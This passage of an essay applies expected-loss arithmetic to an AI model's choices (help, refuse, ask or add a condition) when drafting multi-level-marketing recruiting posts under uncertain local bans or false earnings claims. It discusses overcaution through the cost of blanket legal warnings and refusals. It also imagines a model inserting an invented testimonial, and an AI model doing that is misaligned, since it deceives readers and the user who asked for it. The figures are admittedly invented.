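| Help with a condition | 0.05 + (0.3 × 2 × 0.5) | 0.35 |
| Ask, with perfect answers | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Ask, with the errors above | 0.1 + (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.13) | 0.32 |

The 0.13 in the last row is the cost of misjudging the law one time in ten, or 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.7).

The values assigned to each outcome are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If wrongly helping were ten times as bad as wrongly refusing, helping would be better than refusing only when *p* was below about 9%, and asking, even with the errors above, would be better than helping once *p* passed about 2.5%. A high ratio seems reasonable where recruits face heavy fines, since a seller the model refuses can still write the post unaided.

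OpenAI similarly advises its models, though without the arithmetic, to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another one. A wrong guess in that case wastes a few seconds, but one about a recruiting post could do much more harm. OpenAI also recommends asking and starting work at the same time where possible. For a short post, this amounts to helping with a condition, because the user can copy the draft without answering the question.

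Asking where the readers are can't settle every doubt. If the user says they are in India, it is still uncertain whether the pay plan is legal, because the law itself is unclear. Suppose the model puts the chance of a ban at 50%, and the loss is 1 for helping now, 0.5 for refusing and 0.55 for helping with a condition. Refusing has the lowest loss, so the model should probably hold off on the recruiting post, explain why, and offer to write an ad for the supplements instead.

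The parties may also be in several countries. A 30% chance that all of a post's readers live under a ban is different from certainty that 30% of them do. In the second case, the user can send the post only to places that allow it, which some platforms make easy.

### When the claim is false

Now suppose the user asks the model to invent an income figure. Helping does a harm of 2 whether the readers are in Madrid or Mumbai, because they may pay for a starter kit after believing a lie. Refusing does no harm to an honest seller, so the chance of a local ban doesn't affect the decision. The harm of helping can be greater in a poor country, where losing $200 hurts more, but helping isn't the better choice anywhere.

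Often the model doesn't know whether a claim is false. The same calculation then applies, with *p* as the chance that the claim is false, and the useful question to ask is "Where does this figure come from?" Asking it doesn't break OpenAI's rule against asking about intent, and an honest seller should be able to answer.

This also makes lying about location less of a problem. Someone who wants a truthful post about multi-level selling for readers in China can say that the readers are in Taiwan, where it is legal, and will probably get the post. The same lie does not help someone who wants a post with invented earnings.

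### Three drafts of the recruiting post

The truthful draft reads: "My best month brought in $2,000. The typical seller makes $200 a year after expenses, and the starter kit costs $80." The figures come from the company's records. The second draft keeps only the sentence about the best month. In the last draft, the user wants to say "Every new seller makes $5,000 a month" and admits that the number is made up.

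| Draft | Readers' country unknown | Readers in the United States | Readers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Help if a ban is unlikely; otherwise ask or add a condition | Help, unless the plan looks like a pyramid scheme | Refuse and explain the ban |
| Silent about typical earnings | Add typical earnings and expenses or remove the figure, then treat as truthful | Same correction, then help | Refuse, because the correction doesn't make it lawful |
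| Invented earnings | Refuse the figure and offer a truthful version | Refuse the figure and offer a truthful version | Refuse the figure and the recruiting post |

Small clues can be enough to decide whether to write the truthful draft. If the post is in Spanish and mentions a meeting in Madrid, it is almost certainly not meant for China, and the model should write it without asking. A draft in simplified Chinese is probably for mainland China, but it could be for Malaysia, which licenses multi-level selling. If the model puts the chance of a ban at 60%, the expected loss is 1.2 from helping and 0.4 from refusing. The expected loss from asking is about 0.31, assuming that a user who can't answer gets a refusal and the other errors stay the same, so it is still slightly better than refusing.

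The silent draft needs a correction more than a refusal. The user may not realise that a true sentence can mislead, so the model can ask for the company's figures on typical earnings. If the company has none, the model should leave out the $2,000 and describe the products and the cost of joining. A user who sees the typical figure and still insists on hiding it is much closer to the third case.

If a user asks for an invented earnings figure, the model should say plainly that it won't make one up. A vague reply about "local regulations" would be misleading, because it suggests that the lie would be fine somewhere else. When the law is the reason for a refusal, the model should name the country it has assumed so that the user can correct a wrong guess.

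### Should the operator or the model carry the duty?

The law doesn't currently treat AI systems as legal persons, so a model can't carry a legal duty. The practical choice is between making operators responsible for complying with local law and designing models that check it themselves.

The operator is usually better placed than the model to work out which permission rules apply. A direct-selling company knows where it holds licences and where its sellers recruit, and it can pay a lawyer once and put the result in the system prompt. A model would have to work this out in every conversation, with less information. A legal duty on operators would also give them a reason to tell the model which countries are involved. The model should generally accept what the operator tells it, unless the conversation contradicts it, as when the instructions say that all readers are in Ohio but the draft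 advertises a meeting in Shanghai.

This works less well for general chatbots, where the AI company is itself the operator and does not know who will read each response. The user then has to supply the country, and the model has to ask for it when it matters.

Liability has limits as well. Lawfare reports that some participants in the law-following workshop thought courts could adapt the rules that make employers liable for their employees' actions. Others doubted that this would change much, because insurers would pay many of the claims, and insurance against cyberattacks doesn't seem to have improved security. Liability can also be unfair if the model behaves worse than the person instructing it. A seller who asks for "a friendly recruiting post" and receives one with an invented testimonial is partly to blame for publishing it, but didn't ask for a fake. Developers should therefore train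 models not to deceive readers, whatever duties the operator has.

### The cost of constant warnings

A cautious company might add a legal warning to every promotion. On the earlier figures, a warning costs 0.05 and halves the expected cost of unlawful use, so it is worth adding only if the chance of a ban is above 5%. If the chance is 1%, the warning costs five times as much as it saves.

Overuse also makes the necessary warnings less effective. If users get so used to warnings that only one in ten notices them, a warning is worth adding only when the chance of a ban is at least 25%. Users do seem to dislike unnecessary warnings. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it cut unnecessary caveats and said the changes reflected user feedback.

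But models also leave out warnings that people need. Ceron and colleagues checked whether answers that gave guidance included suitable disclaimers and referrals to professionals. The models failed on 21% of questions that called for judgement or advice and 7% of simple factual ones. The researchers acknowledge that their standard puts safety ahead of users' autonomy, and someone with different priorities would count fewer failures.

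OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. For someone selling supplements part-time, "Chinese law bans this post, so leave out your group in Shanghai" passes that test, while "Laws vary, so consult a professional", which is about as long, rarely does.
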